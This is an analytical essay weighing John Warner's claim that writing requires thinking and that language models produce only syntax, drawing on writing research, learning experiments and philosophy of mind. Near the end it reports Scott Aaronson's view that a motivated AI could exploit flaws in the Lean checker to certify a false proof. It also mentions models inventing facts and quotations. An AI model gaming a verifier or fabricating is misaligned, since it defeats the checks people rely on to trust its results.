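# John Warner's argument that writing is thinking and that language models produce only syntax

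## Warner's argument and its premises

John Warner, an American writer and writing teacher, argues that writing is a way of thinking, feeling and reaching a reader, and that programs such as ChatGPT therefore do not write, however fluent their prose. He says they "generate syntax" instead. These programs are large language models (LLMs), which engineers train on large amounts of text to produce new text one small piece at a time. Warner developed the argument for teachers who wondered what to do about essays that a machine can produce in seconds. But it rests on a claim about what does and doesn't happen inside an LLM, which people with no stake in student essays also dispute.

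Warner taught college students for about two decades. He worked at the University of Illinois, Virginia Tech, Clemson and the College of Charleston, according to *How to Think About Writing in the Age of AI* (2025), a Teaching in Higher Ed podcast interview. He writes a column on education for *Inside Higher Ed*, a trade publication for colleges, and one on books for the *Chicago Tribune*. In an earlier book, *Why They Can't Write* (2018), he blamed formulaic assignments and standardized tests for much of what professors dislike in student prose. *Inside Higher Ed* reported that he also questioned how heavily colleges rely on adjunct instructors to teach writing.

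Warner's claim about machines dates to December 2022, when he tested OpenAI's newly released ChatGPT for his newsletter *ChatGPT Can't Kill Anything Worth Preserving*. He asked the chatbot for a short story about an eighth-grader and a boy called Billy, then for more atmosphere, then for the style of the political columnist Molly Ivins, and found the prose better each time. He also gave it a sample question from the Advanced Placement literature exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, and judged that its answer would earn the top score. He noted that an earlier model had failed at creative writing in a 2021 test and that ChatGPT no longer would. Still, he said that the program "does not write" but arranges word patterns into "fluent English syntax". His argument therefore doesn't depend on the prose being bad, and the better models released since then are not evidence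 against it just because they are better.

Two columns from 2023 gave the reasons. Boston University's guidance for writing instructors quotes one of them: "If text is produced without thinking, that's not writing." In the other, *Reject Automated Grading of Student Writing*, Warner (2023) wrote that LLMs cannot read, think or feel. He also repeated a sentence he had first published about ten years earlier, that the purpose of writing is to communicate with an audience. That half of the argument therefore predates ChatGPT and began as an objection to software that grades essays.

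Basic Books published Warner's *More Than Words* in February 2025. Its chapter titles include "Only humans write", "Writing is thinking" and "Writing is feeling". A revised paperback, published on October 27, 2026, added resources for teachers and students. In November 2026, Warner recast the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) in schools as one about values in *What (if Anything) Do We Value About Teaching Writing?*

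### How a language model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "loss" is probably a single token, while a rare surname may take four or five. Given some text, the program computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It picks one by a weighted random draw, called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

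Take the words "We are sorry for your". The numbers below are invented, but a real model's output has this form.

| Next token | In reply to news of a death | In reply to a complaint about a late parcel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| loss | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| pain | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| trouble | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| inconvenience | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| all other tokens together | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The five words are the same in both columns, but their probabilities differ because the program computes them from everything that came before, including the message it is answering. After news of a death, about 80 draws in 100 produce "loss". Operators can make likely words even more likely by lowering a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 it squares them, so odds of 10 to 1 for "loss" over "pain" become 100 to 1.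 At the ordinary setting of T = 1, if a full stop has a probability of 0.5 after "loss", the chance of getting "loss" and then a full stop is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The probability of any longer passage is calculated the same way, by multiplying one probability for each token.

These probabilities come from training, in which engineers run the program over a vast body of text and compare its probabilities at each point with the token that came next. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the program gave to that token. In the reply to news of a death, the penalty is −ln 0.80, about 0.22, if the actual token was "loss", and −ln 0.01, about 4.6, if it was "inconvenience". An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the program's weights, the billions of stored numbers from which it computes probabilities, to reduce the penalty. The weights normally stay fixed after training, while the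 program computes new probabilities for each new text. Warner blurred this distinction slightly in the Teaching in Higher Ed interview, where he gave "weights" as the programmers' name for the probabilities themselves.

A model with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so companies train it further. In one common method, people compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model on these judgments to score replies, then adjust the LLM's weights so that its replies score higher. In another method, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether code runs or a proof is valid. The score often covers a whole reply or a long stretch of work, and it no longer depends on matching what a human author wrote next.

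### What Warner means by writing and by syntax

Warner gives his most compact definition of writing in *Teach Writing, Not Document Production* (2025), an *Inside Higher Ed* column. He says text is writing when it comes from "a unique intelligence acting to intentionally communicate a message", and when that message fulfills a purpose and meets the needs of a specific audience. He uses "unique intelligence" to mean a person's mind as shaped by their own experience.

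This definition covers intention and audience but doesn't mention thinking. Elsewhere in the same column, Warner more or less equates knowing how to write with knowing how to think, and he goes further in his talks and his book. Iona University's *The Importance of Writing and Reading in the Age of AI* (2025), which announces one of those talks, reproduces a passage that describes writing as both the expression and the exploration of an idea, so that the idea may change as the writer tries to get it onto the page. The passage ends, "Removing thinking from writing renders an act not writing." A line from the book, quoted by the school librarian Kimberly Hirsh (2025), puts feeling alongside thinking by describing writing as "an embodied act of thinking and feeling".

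Read strictly, the column's wording would also disqualify as writing a letter that fails to meet its reader's needs. Warner can hardly intend this, since a bad letter is still writing. His case against LLMs requires only that a writer aim to meet those needs, not that the writer succeed.

Warner uses "syntax" more broadly than linguists do. In linguistics it means sentence structure, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same syntax but different meanings. Warner means fluent text considered apart from any thought or intention behind it. (The philosopher John Searle uses the word differently again, for handling symbols by their form alone.) When an LLM produces "We are sorry for your loss", the sentence has both a structure and a conventional English meaning, but on Warner's view nobody is sorry. People also produce syntax in Warner's sense as a by-product whenever they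 write, but his point is that such text can be produced without the thinking that writing involves.

### The argument in steps

Warner is an essayist and does not number his premises. In order, they come to this:

1. Text is writing only if thinking and feeling went into making it (the process claim).
2. Text is writing only if a particular mind means it for an audience (the intention claim).
3. LLMs produce text by predicting probable tokens.
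4. A system that works this way does not think, feel or intend.

Therefore LLMs do not write.

Warner states the last two premises in one sentence of the 2025 column, saying that LLMs run on "probabilistic patterns" and lack the capacity to think, feel or communicate with intention. *Against the Bullshit Machines*, a review in The Bulwark, quotes a blunter version from his book, in which he says that "fetching tokens based on weighted probabilities" is a different process from what happens when humans write.

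The argument is valid, and it needs only one of its two definitions of writing. If premises 3 and 4 are true, an LLM does not think, feel or intend anything as it produces text. Either the process claim or the intention claim is then enough to disqualify the output as writing. Proving that plenty of good writing involves no feeling would undermine the process claim but not the intention claim. To escape the conclusion, a critic has to reject premise 4, reject both definitions, or combine the two approaches by holding that LLMs do have intentions and denying that writing takes thought and feeling. Premise 4 is also harder to overcome than it looks, because it denies thought, feeling and intention separately. Showing that LLMs think, for example, would not satisfy the process claim if they do not feel.

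Further training complicates premise 3, which otherwise seems safe because it only describes the engineering. After the first stage of training, a token's probability is an estimate of how often human text would continue that way. Reward training changes what the probability represents. Suppose that, for the parcel complaint, raters prefer replies that offer a refund over replies that only apologise. Training then raises the probability of early tokens that tend to lead to a refund offer, so the probability of each first word already depends on how replies with that opening tend to end. The program still computes probabilities and samples from them, and in that sense premise 3 is true of LLMs in general. But "probable" now means less "common in human text" and more "part of a reply that scores well". When Warner called the process "a kind of mimicry" in the podcast interview, he described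 the first stage of training and left out the second.

None of this proves that LLMs have aims, but saying that the machine repeats whatever usually comes next is not enough to get from premise 3 to premise 4. Warner needs to explain why selection for successful replies falls short of intending, or why no process that consists of token draws could amount to thought. Examples of failures don't explain either. In the same interview, he gave the example of ChatGPT being unable to count the r's in "strawberry", but that difficulty arose largely because tokens hide the spelling of words, and current models count them correctly.

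The conclusion is also limited to LLMs working alone. The case is harder when a person prompts, selects and edits, because that person brings thought and intention to the text. Warner raised this case in *AI for Me, but Not for Thee* (2026), when discussing articles by Dartmouth College's provost.

### The separate claim about loss

Warner also claims that people lose something when they let LLMs write for them. On the podcast he illustrated this with Tang, a powdered orange drink advertised in his childhood as the drink of astronauts. Tang is useful on a rocket, but he worries about a generation that grows up calling it orange juice and forgets that the two were different.

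A person can hold either claim without the other. A human ghostwriter thinks, feels and intends, so a ghostwritten essay is writing by Warner's tests, but the student who bought it has still missed the practice. Someone can also agree that LLMs produce only syntax and see no loss in giving them a dull job. Warner agrees about some jobs. In *AI Can't Do Student Peer Review* (2025), he calls himself a skeptic of generative AI but not a refuser. He wishes he could have handed over documents such as faculty activity reports, interview transcripts and progress emails to a superior with little to do. The uses he accepts stop well short of condolences. Publishers Weekly's review of *More Than Words* mentions his discussion of Vanderbilt University staff who used ChatGPT to compose a statement after the 2023 mass shooting at Michigan State University.

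Warner has defended the value claim on an assumption that would cast serious doubt on premise 4. He told Teaching in Higher Ed that even if a machine could do everything he and his interviewer do, and do it better, in ten years, people would still have to live their days, deal with one another and have access to their own minds. If he is right, the value claim depends on what writing does for the people who do it, which researchers can study directly, and not on any discovery about machines.

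### School writing as simulation

Warner holds that only humans write, but he does not count everything a human types as writing. By his definition, much of what students hand in is not writing, and this was true before ChatGPT. He calls it a simulation of writing, in which the student follows a template such as the five-paragraph essay (an opening with a thesis, three paragraphs of support, a conclusion). Such an essay does well on standardized tests but has no reader who wants to know what it says. Warner says schools made a mistake when they trained students "to write like an algorithm", a line that the writer Austin Kleon picked out.

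Warner's evidence is mostly from his own classrooms. On the second day of a course, he used to offer first-year students a hypothetical deal: everyone gets an A, the class never meets, and nobody learns anything. Warner recalls that 60 to 65 percent said they would take it the first time he asked, and 85 percent did six or seven years later. This informal poll is better evidence of what students think grades are for than of how they think while they write. He also criticises his own teaching. In the early 2000s he had 30 or 40 keyboard shortcuts that pasted stock comments into student papers, and he realised that he was skimming the papers for expected errors instead of reading them. This was partly because he had so many students. The National Council of Teachers of English recommends 45 per instructor, and he never had fewer than 65 in a semester and sometimes had more than 150.

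An LLM can produce such simulations with no effort from the student, so Warner thinks ChatGPT exposed a problem more than it created one. Of the reasons students gave him for using it, he is most bothered that they were "pretty sure" the machine would do a better job. His remedy is to grade the process. He collects the work that comes before the final draft, asks students how and why they did things, and talks to them one at a time. He describes a course that invites students to produce their text with an LLM as a course in document production, meaning making texts that serve a purpose without the work of writing. He allows that such a course could be useful, but he objects to calling it a writing course and to giving credit for LLM text in a course meant to develop students' writing.

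Warner needs a strict definition of writing to exclude school prose. A student who fills in a five-paragraph template still chooses her examples and intends to show a particular teacher that she has read the book. On a generous reading of Warner's claims about process and intention, that is writing, though not very interesting writing. To exclude it, he might have to require that the idea be open to change during the writing and that the reader want the message for some reason other than marking it. Those requirements would also exclude much competent adult prose, such as press releases and routine legal letters. Warner seems to accept this for his own activity reports. Alternatively, he could treat writing as a matter of degree. An LLM's output may then rank at zero, but a fair amount of human prose would rank only slightly higher.

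## Is writing a way of thinking and feeling?

To support his claim that writing takes thinking and feeling, Warner mostly describes what happens when he writes. He explores an idea as he expresses it. The Bulwark's reviewer describes this as finding out what you do and don't think by writing sentences that conflict with each other and drafts that replace each other. In *Resist, Renew, Explore*, Warner (2026) published an address he had given at the University of Maine at Augusta that September, and said he had struggled over it for weeks. He had reached a seventh version by the day of the ceremony and was still changing it on stage.

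Warner's example for feeling is more personal. While writing his novel *The Funny Man* (2011), he followed a small plot twist to a scene that made him cry harder than he had when his father died five years earlier. This is persuasive evidence that writing can stir strong feeling in the writer, but weaker evidence that writing requires feeling, since he presumably wrote most of the novel's other scenes without crying.

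In the Maine address, Warner also told the audience that two words would send many of them back in time, and then said "cinnamon rolls". When he had done this before, between 22 and 46 percent of people thought of a Cinnabon, a chain bakery, but he points out that each of them remembered a different moment there. He concludes that experience makes every person's intelligence unique, and that AI has no experience to draw on. The exercise shows how differently people respond to the same words. But nobody in the hall was writing, and the words would have worked just as well on a machine-printed sign. The exercise supports the claim that human writers have their own experience to draw on, but it doesn't settle whether a text must draw on experience to count as writing.

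### The idea in writing research

People who study writing have long made arguments like Warner's. In "Writing as a Mode of Learning" (1977), Janet Emig argued that writing is a unique way to learn, different even from talking, because hand, eye and brain work together and writers can immediately reread their words. Emig reasoned from psychology and from how writers work, and did not run an experiment.

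For "A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing" (1981), Linda Flower and John Hayes asked people to think aloud as they wrote. They concluded that planning, putting ideas into sentences and revising can interrupt one another at any moment instead of following a fixed order. They also found that writers change their goals because of what they learn as they write. This is close to Warner's claim that expressing and exploring happen together.

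In *The Psychology of Written Composition* (1987), Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished two ways of writing. In knowledge telling, a writer puts down what the topic brings to mind until nothing more comes. In knowledge transforming, the problems of what to say and how to say it keep changing each other. A story in Warner's book can illustrate the difference. A schoolteacher had his class write instructions for making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, follow them to the letter, and eat the results. A child who is telling what she knows lists bread, peanut butter and jelly, while a child who is transforming it imagines someone obeying her words, realises they would put the unopened jar on the bread, and has to work out steps she had never needed to put into words.

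Bereiter and Scardamalia's distinction supports Warner's complaint that school templates train students to go through the motions, but it also counts against a strict version of his process claim. Knowledge telling involves some thought, if only the effort of remembering, but the idea hardly changes as the writer writes it down. Bereiter and Scardamalia still regarded it as an ordinary way of writing, especially among children.

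### Three claims in one slogan

People use "writing is thinking" to make at least three claims. A modest one is that writing often helps people think. Another is that writing is a form of thinking, as mental arithmetic is. A third, the process claim, is that text made without thought is not writing.

*Writing as a Way of Thinking*, an essay in the technology publication Every, accepts the slogan "writing is thinking" if it means that writing is one part of thinking, but not if it means that the two are identical. Paul Graham (2022), an essayist and investor, goes further and argues that people can do a certain kind of thinking only by writing. Someone could agree with all of this and still call an LLM's output writing, because even if every human author thinks while writing, that doesn't settle what to call text produced in some other way.

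An experiment can't settle the process claim either. Researchers can compare how much people learn when they write and when they don't, or when they write alone and with help. If writing helps them learn, that supports the modest claim. But the results wouldn't show what counts as writing, just as a study showing that walking is good for the heart wouldn't show whether standing on a moving walkway counts as walking. To defend the process claim, Warner has to argue that his definition correctly separates writing from what isn't writing.

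The student essays that started the debate show how easily the claims get mixed up. Denison University's classroom exercise *Writing as Thinking vs. AI as Thinking* contrasts Warner with Owen Kichizo Terry, a Columbia student who wrote in 2023 that AI could easily do most of the thinking in a college essay. Terry concluded that writing was no longer much of an exercise in thinking. Warner could accept all of Terry's facts and reply that the students had stopped writing. They disagree about what the word "writing" means, and Warner thinks a lot depends on it.

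### Experiments on writing and learning

The best evidence for the modest claim comes from schools. Steve Graham, Sharlene Kiuhara and Meade MacKay (2020) pooled 56 experiments in which pupils in grades 1 to 12 wrote about what they were studying in science, social studies or mathematics. Compared with classes that covered the same content in the same time, writing raised learning by 0.30 standard deviations on average, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The benefit was similar across subjects and age groups. It also did not vary detectably with the kind of writing the pupils did, which counts slightly against the view that the benefit comes from open-ended exploration.

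A much more famous study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), has much weaker evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Over three sessions, one group of 18 used an LLM, another used a search engine and the third used no tool. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which LLM users wrote unaided and unaided writers got the LLM. The team reported that LLM users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and recalled them worst. The researchers called the lasting harm "cognitive debt".

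In a comment on that study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the design needed about 159 participants. They noted that some comparisons between essay topics relied on two to four essays per group, and that the study's team did not clearly explain how it had corrected for up to 1,000 statistical analyses. In one frequency band, the LLM group seemed to have more significant connections than the unaided group. People who used a search engine could also quote their essays as well as people who used no tool, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that relying on any outside tool builds up cognitive debt.

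The recall result also has a simpler explanation, since people are more likely to remember sentences they wrote than sentences they pasted in, and the LLM users had written fewer. Even if larger studies confirmed every finding, they would show only that people think less about an essay when ChatGPT supplies the text, which Warner's critics don't deny.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, ran a larger test with a result less favorable to Warner. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They let a randomly chosen group use AI through a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, and about 70 percent of that group did. All the students then took a test without AI, and returned a week later to take another test and write another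 essay, also without AI.

Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. The researchers estimate that students who broke the rules and looked things up could account for about a fifth of that gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the students who had used AI led by 3.9 points (0.21 SD) on the test and 0.24 SD on the essay. Both later results narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

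These students had also spent less of their time writing. Writing took up 53.4 percent of the other group's learning time, and access to AI lowered that share by about 5 points while reading and searching rose by about 4. On average, then, students learned a bit more while writing a bit less. What they asked the AI to do seems to have mattered, as the differences from the group without AI suggest:

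| How students used AI | Essay written with AI allowed | Unaided essay a week later | Unaided test a week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To explain things | +0.09 SD | +0.23 SD | +0.24 SD |
| To explain and to write | +0.89 SD | +0.25 SD | +0.28 SD |
| To do the work for them | +1.50 SD | −0.14 SD | −0.24 SD |

Students who had the AI do the work handed in by far the best essays but showed no benefit a week later. This fits Warner's argument, but students chose how to use the AI, and only 9 percent of users, or six or seven people, were in this group. Contractor and Reyes also cite six experiments in which other researchers randomly steered learners away from having AI do the work. Later test scores rose in four of them.

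All these results concern learning, mostly of material that someone else had already worked out. None of the researchers tested whether students discovered their own views on gene editing, which is closer to what Warner values. They also measured little about feeling, though Contractor and Reyes did ask about enjoyment, which was 11 percent higher with AI.

### What AI suggestions do to the act of writing

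*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) comes nearer to the process claim because it examines what happens while people write. The researchers asked 19 people to write a short opinion about social media with an assistant that suggested text whenever they paused for a second or two. Straight afterwards, they replayed each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking. They also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions of an earlier experiment, including 462 without AI.

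In Flower and Hayes's model, a writer starts by searching memory for something to say to a particular audience about the topic. Bhat and colleagues found that AI suggestions often arrived before people had finished that search, and that people then switched to judging whether they agreed with them. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. The median writer with AI took 28 words of a 112-word essay from it but finished only about 10 percent sooner, partly because reading suggestions takes time. Essays shifted toward the topics the assistant raised, and even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal to it. Yet the people interviewed generally felt in full control.

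The assistant ran on a GPT-3 model, which is now very old, and the researchers had deliberately made it take sides. A chatbot that writers choose to consult may interrupt them less. Still, the study is good evidence for Warner's view that AI help can change the activity of writing. It doesn't show that thought disappears, because participants weighed suggestions, argued with them and added stories from their own lives. One said that topics such as misinformation would not have come to mind without the assistant.

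### Thinking without writing, and writing with little thought

People also think by talking, calculating and drawing. Joe Cruz, who chairs the philosophy department at Williams College, made this point in a *New York Times* essay called "What if Writing Isn't Central to Thinking?" He prefers live conversation, and described letting students consult AI for their final essays and then questioning each of them for 45 minutes. Steven Krause, a writing professor at Eastern Michigan University, replied in *I'm a College Professor Too; I'll Take Joe Cruz's Bait*. He notes that Cruz made his case in writing, and that Plato wrote down Socrates's case against writing. Krause thinks his field settled long ago that writing teaches people to think, but he asks who ever said it was the only way. His own classes combine drafts with a lot of talk about them.

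Part of what Emig credited to writing may belong to any method that leaves a record outside the head. In *On Writing as Thinking*, the artist Coco Fusco (2025) compares her written outlines to the preliminary outlines of a drawing, to which she can later add detail. Someone doing long division on paper can also look back at her marks and correct them.

None of these points contradicts the process claim. Warner says that writing requires thought, which doesn't imply that thought requires writing. But they do count against a stronger claim in his book: "To abandon all writing to generative AI is to abandon thinking itself." A person who stopped writing would lose a valuable way of thinking but keep several others.

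Routine prose is a harder case. A clerk who sends the same three-line reminder forty times a day hardly thinks about it by the end of the morning. Her reminder, like the school essays that Warner calls simulations, counts as writing only if very little attention is enough. Warner is comfortable with automating some work of this kind. In Designed for Learning's *John Warner on Why Writing is (Still) Thinking*, a podcast episode from November 2026, he discusses teaching students to recognize when "good enough" AI work serves them well and when they gain from doing the work themselves. Krause, who uses Claude for bureaucratic busywork, takes a similar approach in practice.

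The requirement of feeling is harder to defend. A technician can write a careful warning label for a ladder with plenty of thought and almost no emotion. Warner might reply that she cares whether the reader falls off. But if feeling means only that, it is close to wanting the text to work for its reader, which the claim about intention already covers.

### AI as a prompt to thought

The educator Derek Bruff, in *Generative AI and writing*, agrees with much of Warner's book but says it treats AI almost entirely as a way to avoid writing. He is more interested in AI as a catalyst. His main example is an assignment by Pary Fassihi, whose students ask ChatGPT for feedback on their drafts using questions tied to her grading criteria, such as whether the evidence is relevant, sufficient and well integrated. Fassihi tells students to be sceptical, check the advice and not make every change. They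 then revise the essay and write a short reflection on which feedback they used. Nick Potkalitsky (2025) makes a similar objection in *John Warner’s More Than Words and the Future of Writing*. He and a colleague build prompts that help students work out what they want to say in autobiographical sketches, but leave the writing to the students.

In his book, Warner rejects AI feedback because it could create an official standard of taste, leading students to write to suit an algorithm and never develop their own taste. This is a reasonable worry about a whole school system, but it applies less to Fassihi's assignment, which requires students to decide when the algorithm is wrong.

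Warner (2026), in *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing*, a newsletter post from May, took a harder line. He wrote that people who use ChatGPT for a first draft or to brainstorm are turning writing into "something else", with demonstrably bad results. He was also answering Ethan Mollick, who wrote *Co-Intelligence*. Mollick had complained about the flood of empty AI prose but still has AI check his drafts and play different readers, and he added that "writing may not be thinking for everyone". Warner answered that imagining readers is a skill writers should keep developing themselves, and that nobody needed a chatbot for it before. Even if Warner is right, this shows only that Mollick's method is unnecessary, and Mollick could still be writing when he uses it.

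As evidence of bad results, Warner pointed to a *New York Times* essay by Rebecca Winthrop about research in which AI help narrowed students' ideas. Other researchers have found that the effect depends on the set-up. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,875 essays and found that AI help raised their quality but made their structure more alike. In an experiment reported in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), people helped by GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 alone produced more similar ideas than people without AI, but people who had both models did not. Contractor and Reyes found no increase in similarity.

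Bruff admires one way Warner has used ChatGPT. Warner had it outline a book he had read several years earlier, then used the outline to find the parts he wanted to reread. He can say that this helped him read and sent him back to a human author's words. But an outline also influences which ideas a writer returns to, as a brainstorming session does. A person can think hard about either, so the process claim alone doesn't explain why the outline should be harmless while the brainstorming turns writing into something else.

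On the podcast, Warner stressed how much another person's unique intelligence matters to a writer's development, including his own. A friend's remark can give a writer an idea just as a chatbot's can, and the writer has to do the same work to develop it. If only the chatbot's remark turns writing into something else, the difference must be the remark's source, since the writer may think just as much in both cases.

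## Do language models think, understand or intend?

Warner treats a chatbot's remark differently from a friend's because of premise 4, that nothing inside the chatbot thinks, feels or intends. He usually reaches it by describing how the program works. Goodreads' *More Than Words Quotes* includes the line "at its core, an LLM is just fetching one word after another". His critics agree that an LLM fetches one word after another, but dispute that this is all it does.

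A program could predict the next token in different ways. Take the text "347 × 28 =". A program that gives a high probability to 9,716 may have stored that answer from its training text. If the calculation never appeared there, the program has to do something equivalent to multiplication. It predicts tokens either way. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that concluding a system has no mind from a low-level description of it is a fallacy, which they call "Just an X". People could make the same mistake about a brain by calling it just cells passing signals. So premise 4 needs evidence about what happens inside LLMs and what they can do. Evidence that they think may not settle whether they feel.

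### Thought

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced some of this internal activity in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that go with a particular concept. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore made a very small inference, using an intermediate fact that appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

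The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes a new algorithm for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Researchers had sought for decades an algorithm that does this in time proportional to the network's size without making random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who published it, say that the AI model 6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument and then simplified it. If a graduate student had supplied those ideas, nobody would doubt that she had been thinking.

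In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, the blogger Andy Masley (2026) defends using the word "thinking" for LLMs without claiming that they have experiences. He draws on the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be someone, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that thinking mostly depends on neither, and that current models can replicate the kinds of access it does need.

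The mathematician Nestor Guillen (2026) gives more of the credit to people. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, he regards LLMs as cultural technologies and thinks a new mathematical idea in their output should be a source of pride for all mathematicians. He found support in a September breakthrough on the equations of fluid flow, because Tristan Buckmaster, who announced it, gave considerable credit to ideas from two earlier mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. This is a good reason to share the credit, but it doesn't show that LLMs don't think, since human mathematicians also think when they build on inherited ideas. Premise 4's denial of thought is now harder to defend than its other denials.

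### Understanding

The most famous argument that a program could answer well and understand nothing comes from John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He matches the shapes of the characters to rules, copies out other characters, and passes back answers that look like a native speaker's. Searle concluded that since he wouldn't understand a word of Chinese, following a program can't be enough for understanding. He later argued more generally that programs work on syntax, minds have semantics (meanings), and syntax isn't sufficient for semantics.

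The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still understand nothing. His critics say that this only moves the system inside him. The dispute is hard to settle because Searle tests for understanding by asking what the man in the room is aware of. This makes his argument most persuasive about conscious understanding, which Masley doesn't claim for LLMs.

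Warner's view resembles Searle's, but Warner objects to token prediction in particular, while Searle's argument applies to every program, including one that simulated every cell of a human brain.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument closer to how LLMs learn. Two castaways on separate islands send each other messages by underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the line and impersonates one of the castaways. It manages small talk, but then the other castaway reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and can't help. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between expressions and the communicative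 intentions behind them.

Current LLMs give sensible advice about bears, so the practical test no longer distinguishes them from people. Bender and Koller could reply that the castaway supplies the meaning when he reads the advice. But they limited their claim to systems that learn from form alone, as the octopus does. The octopus is a poor comparison for many of today's models, which also learn from images, from people's judgments of their replies, and from whether their code runs.

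Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen question the claim about form itself in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024). They draw on the philosophical tradition on which a word's reference depends partly on its history in a community. Hilary Putnam, a founder of that tradition, admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because he belonged to a community that used the word for those trees. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that LLMs' words might refer in the same way, since the text they learn from already has that history. This is a good answer to the idea that an LLM must touch a tree before its word "elm" can be about trees, but it depends on whether an LLM can belong to a linguistic community in the relevant way. It also doesn't settle whether LLMs understand their words, since Putnam could refer to elms while knowing very little about them.

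### Truth and the AI proofs

In the passages on Goodreads, Warner calls ChatGPT a bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt distinguished liars, who pay attention to the truth to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Warner adds that LLMs are "fundamentally incapable of judging truth, accuracy, or veracity" and that any apparent judgment is an illusion.

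Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater developed the same idea in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They call speech "soft" bullshit if the speaker has no concern for its truth, and "hard" bullshit if he also tries to mislead the audience about his aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, but whether it produces the hard kind depends on whether it has intentions. Warner denies that it has any, so he can only accuse it of soft bullshit. Frankfurt's own bullshitter wants to give a false impression of himself, so he is an odd model for a machine with no aims.

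Warner's two claims about truth are also different. A person may, like many bullshitters, be an excellent judge of truth and not care about it.

There is plenty of evidence that language models are indifferent to truth. In his May newsletter, Warner discussed Steven Rosenbaum, whose book *The Future of Truth* contained quotations that AI had made up. But the Anthropic researchers found that when a question named a person, Claude's features for declining to answer were active by default, and a familiar name suppressed them. When the name was familiar but Claude had few facts about the person, it sometimes invented an answer. Warner says that an LLM has "no reference points" from which to judge what it produces, but this circuit is a reference point, even if a faulty one.

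The stronger evidence against Warner's claim about judgment comes from mathematics. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids they also differ only in their signs, yet there are quick methods for the determinant and nobody had found one for the permanent. A method is quick in this sense if the number of additions and multiplications it uses grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of rows. The proofs show that no such method exists for the permanent. Anthropic's model proved that the permanent takes at least exp(c(ln n)^(4/3)) operations for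 some positive constant c. This equals n raised to the power c(ln n)^(1/3), which grows with n and so eventually exceeds any fixed power.

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Aaronson says this certifies them well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally demand. So Warner might reply that the LLM only supplies candidate proofs and Lean checks whether they are correct.

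Aaronson (2026) gives some support for this in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post from three days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs. (His title mocks a phrase that Bender and other critics coined for LLMs in 2021.) He notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. So LLMs sometimes present bad proofs as good ones when Lean hasn't checked them. But past bugs in Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to prove something false, though he saw no sign of this happening.

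But Lean only accepts or rejects what it receives. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, with ten legal moves at each step and only one that leads to the theorem. There are then 10^100 possible sequences, far too many to try. Lean can confirm that a move is legal, but a legal move may lead nowhere, so the LLM has to favor promising moves long before Lean can approve the finished proof. Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches the conjecture that mathematicians care about, so someone has to judge that.

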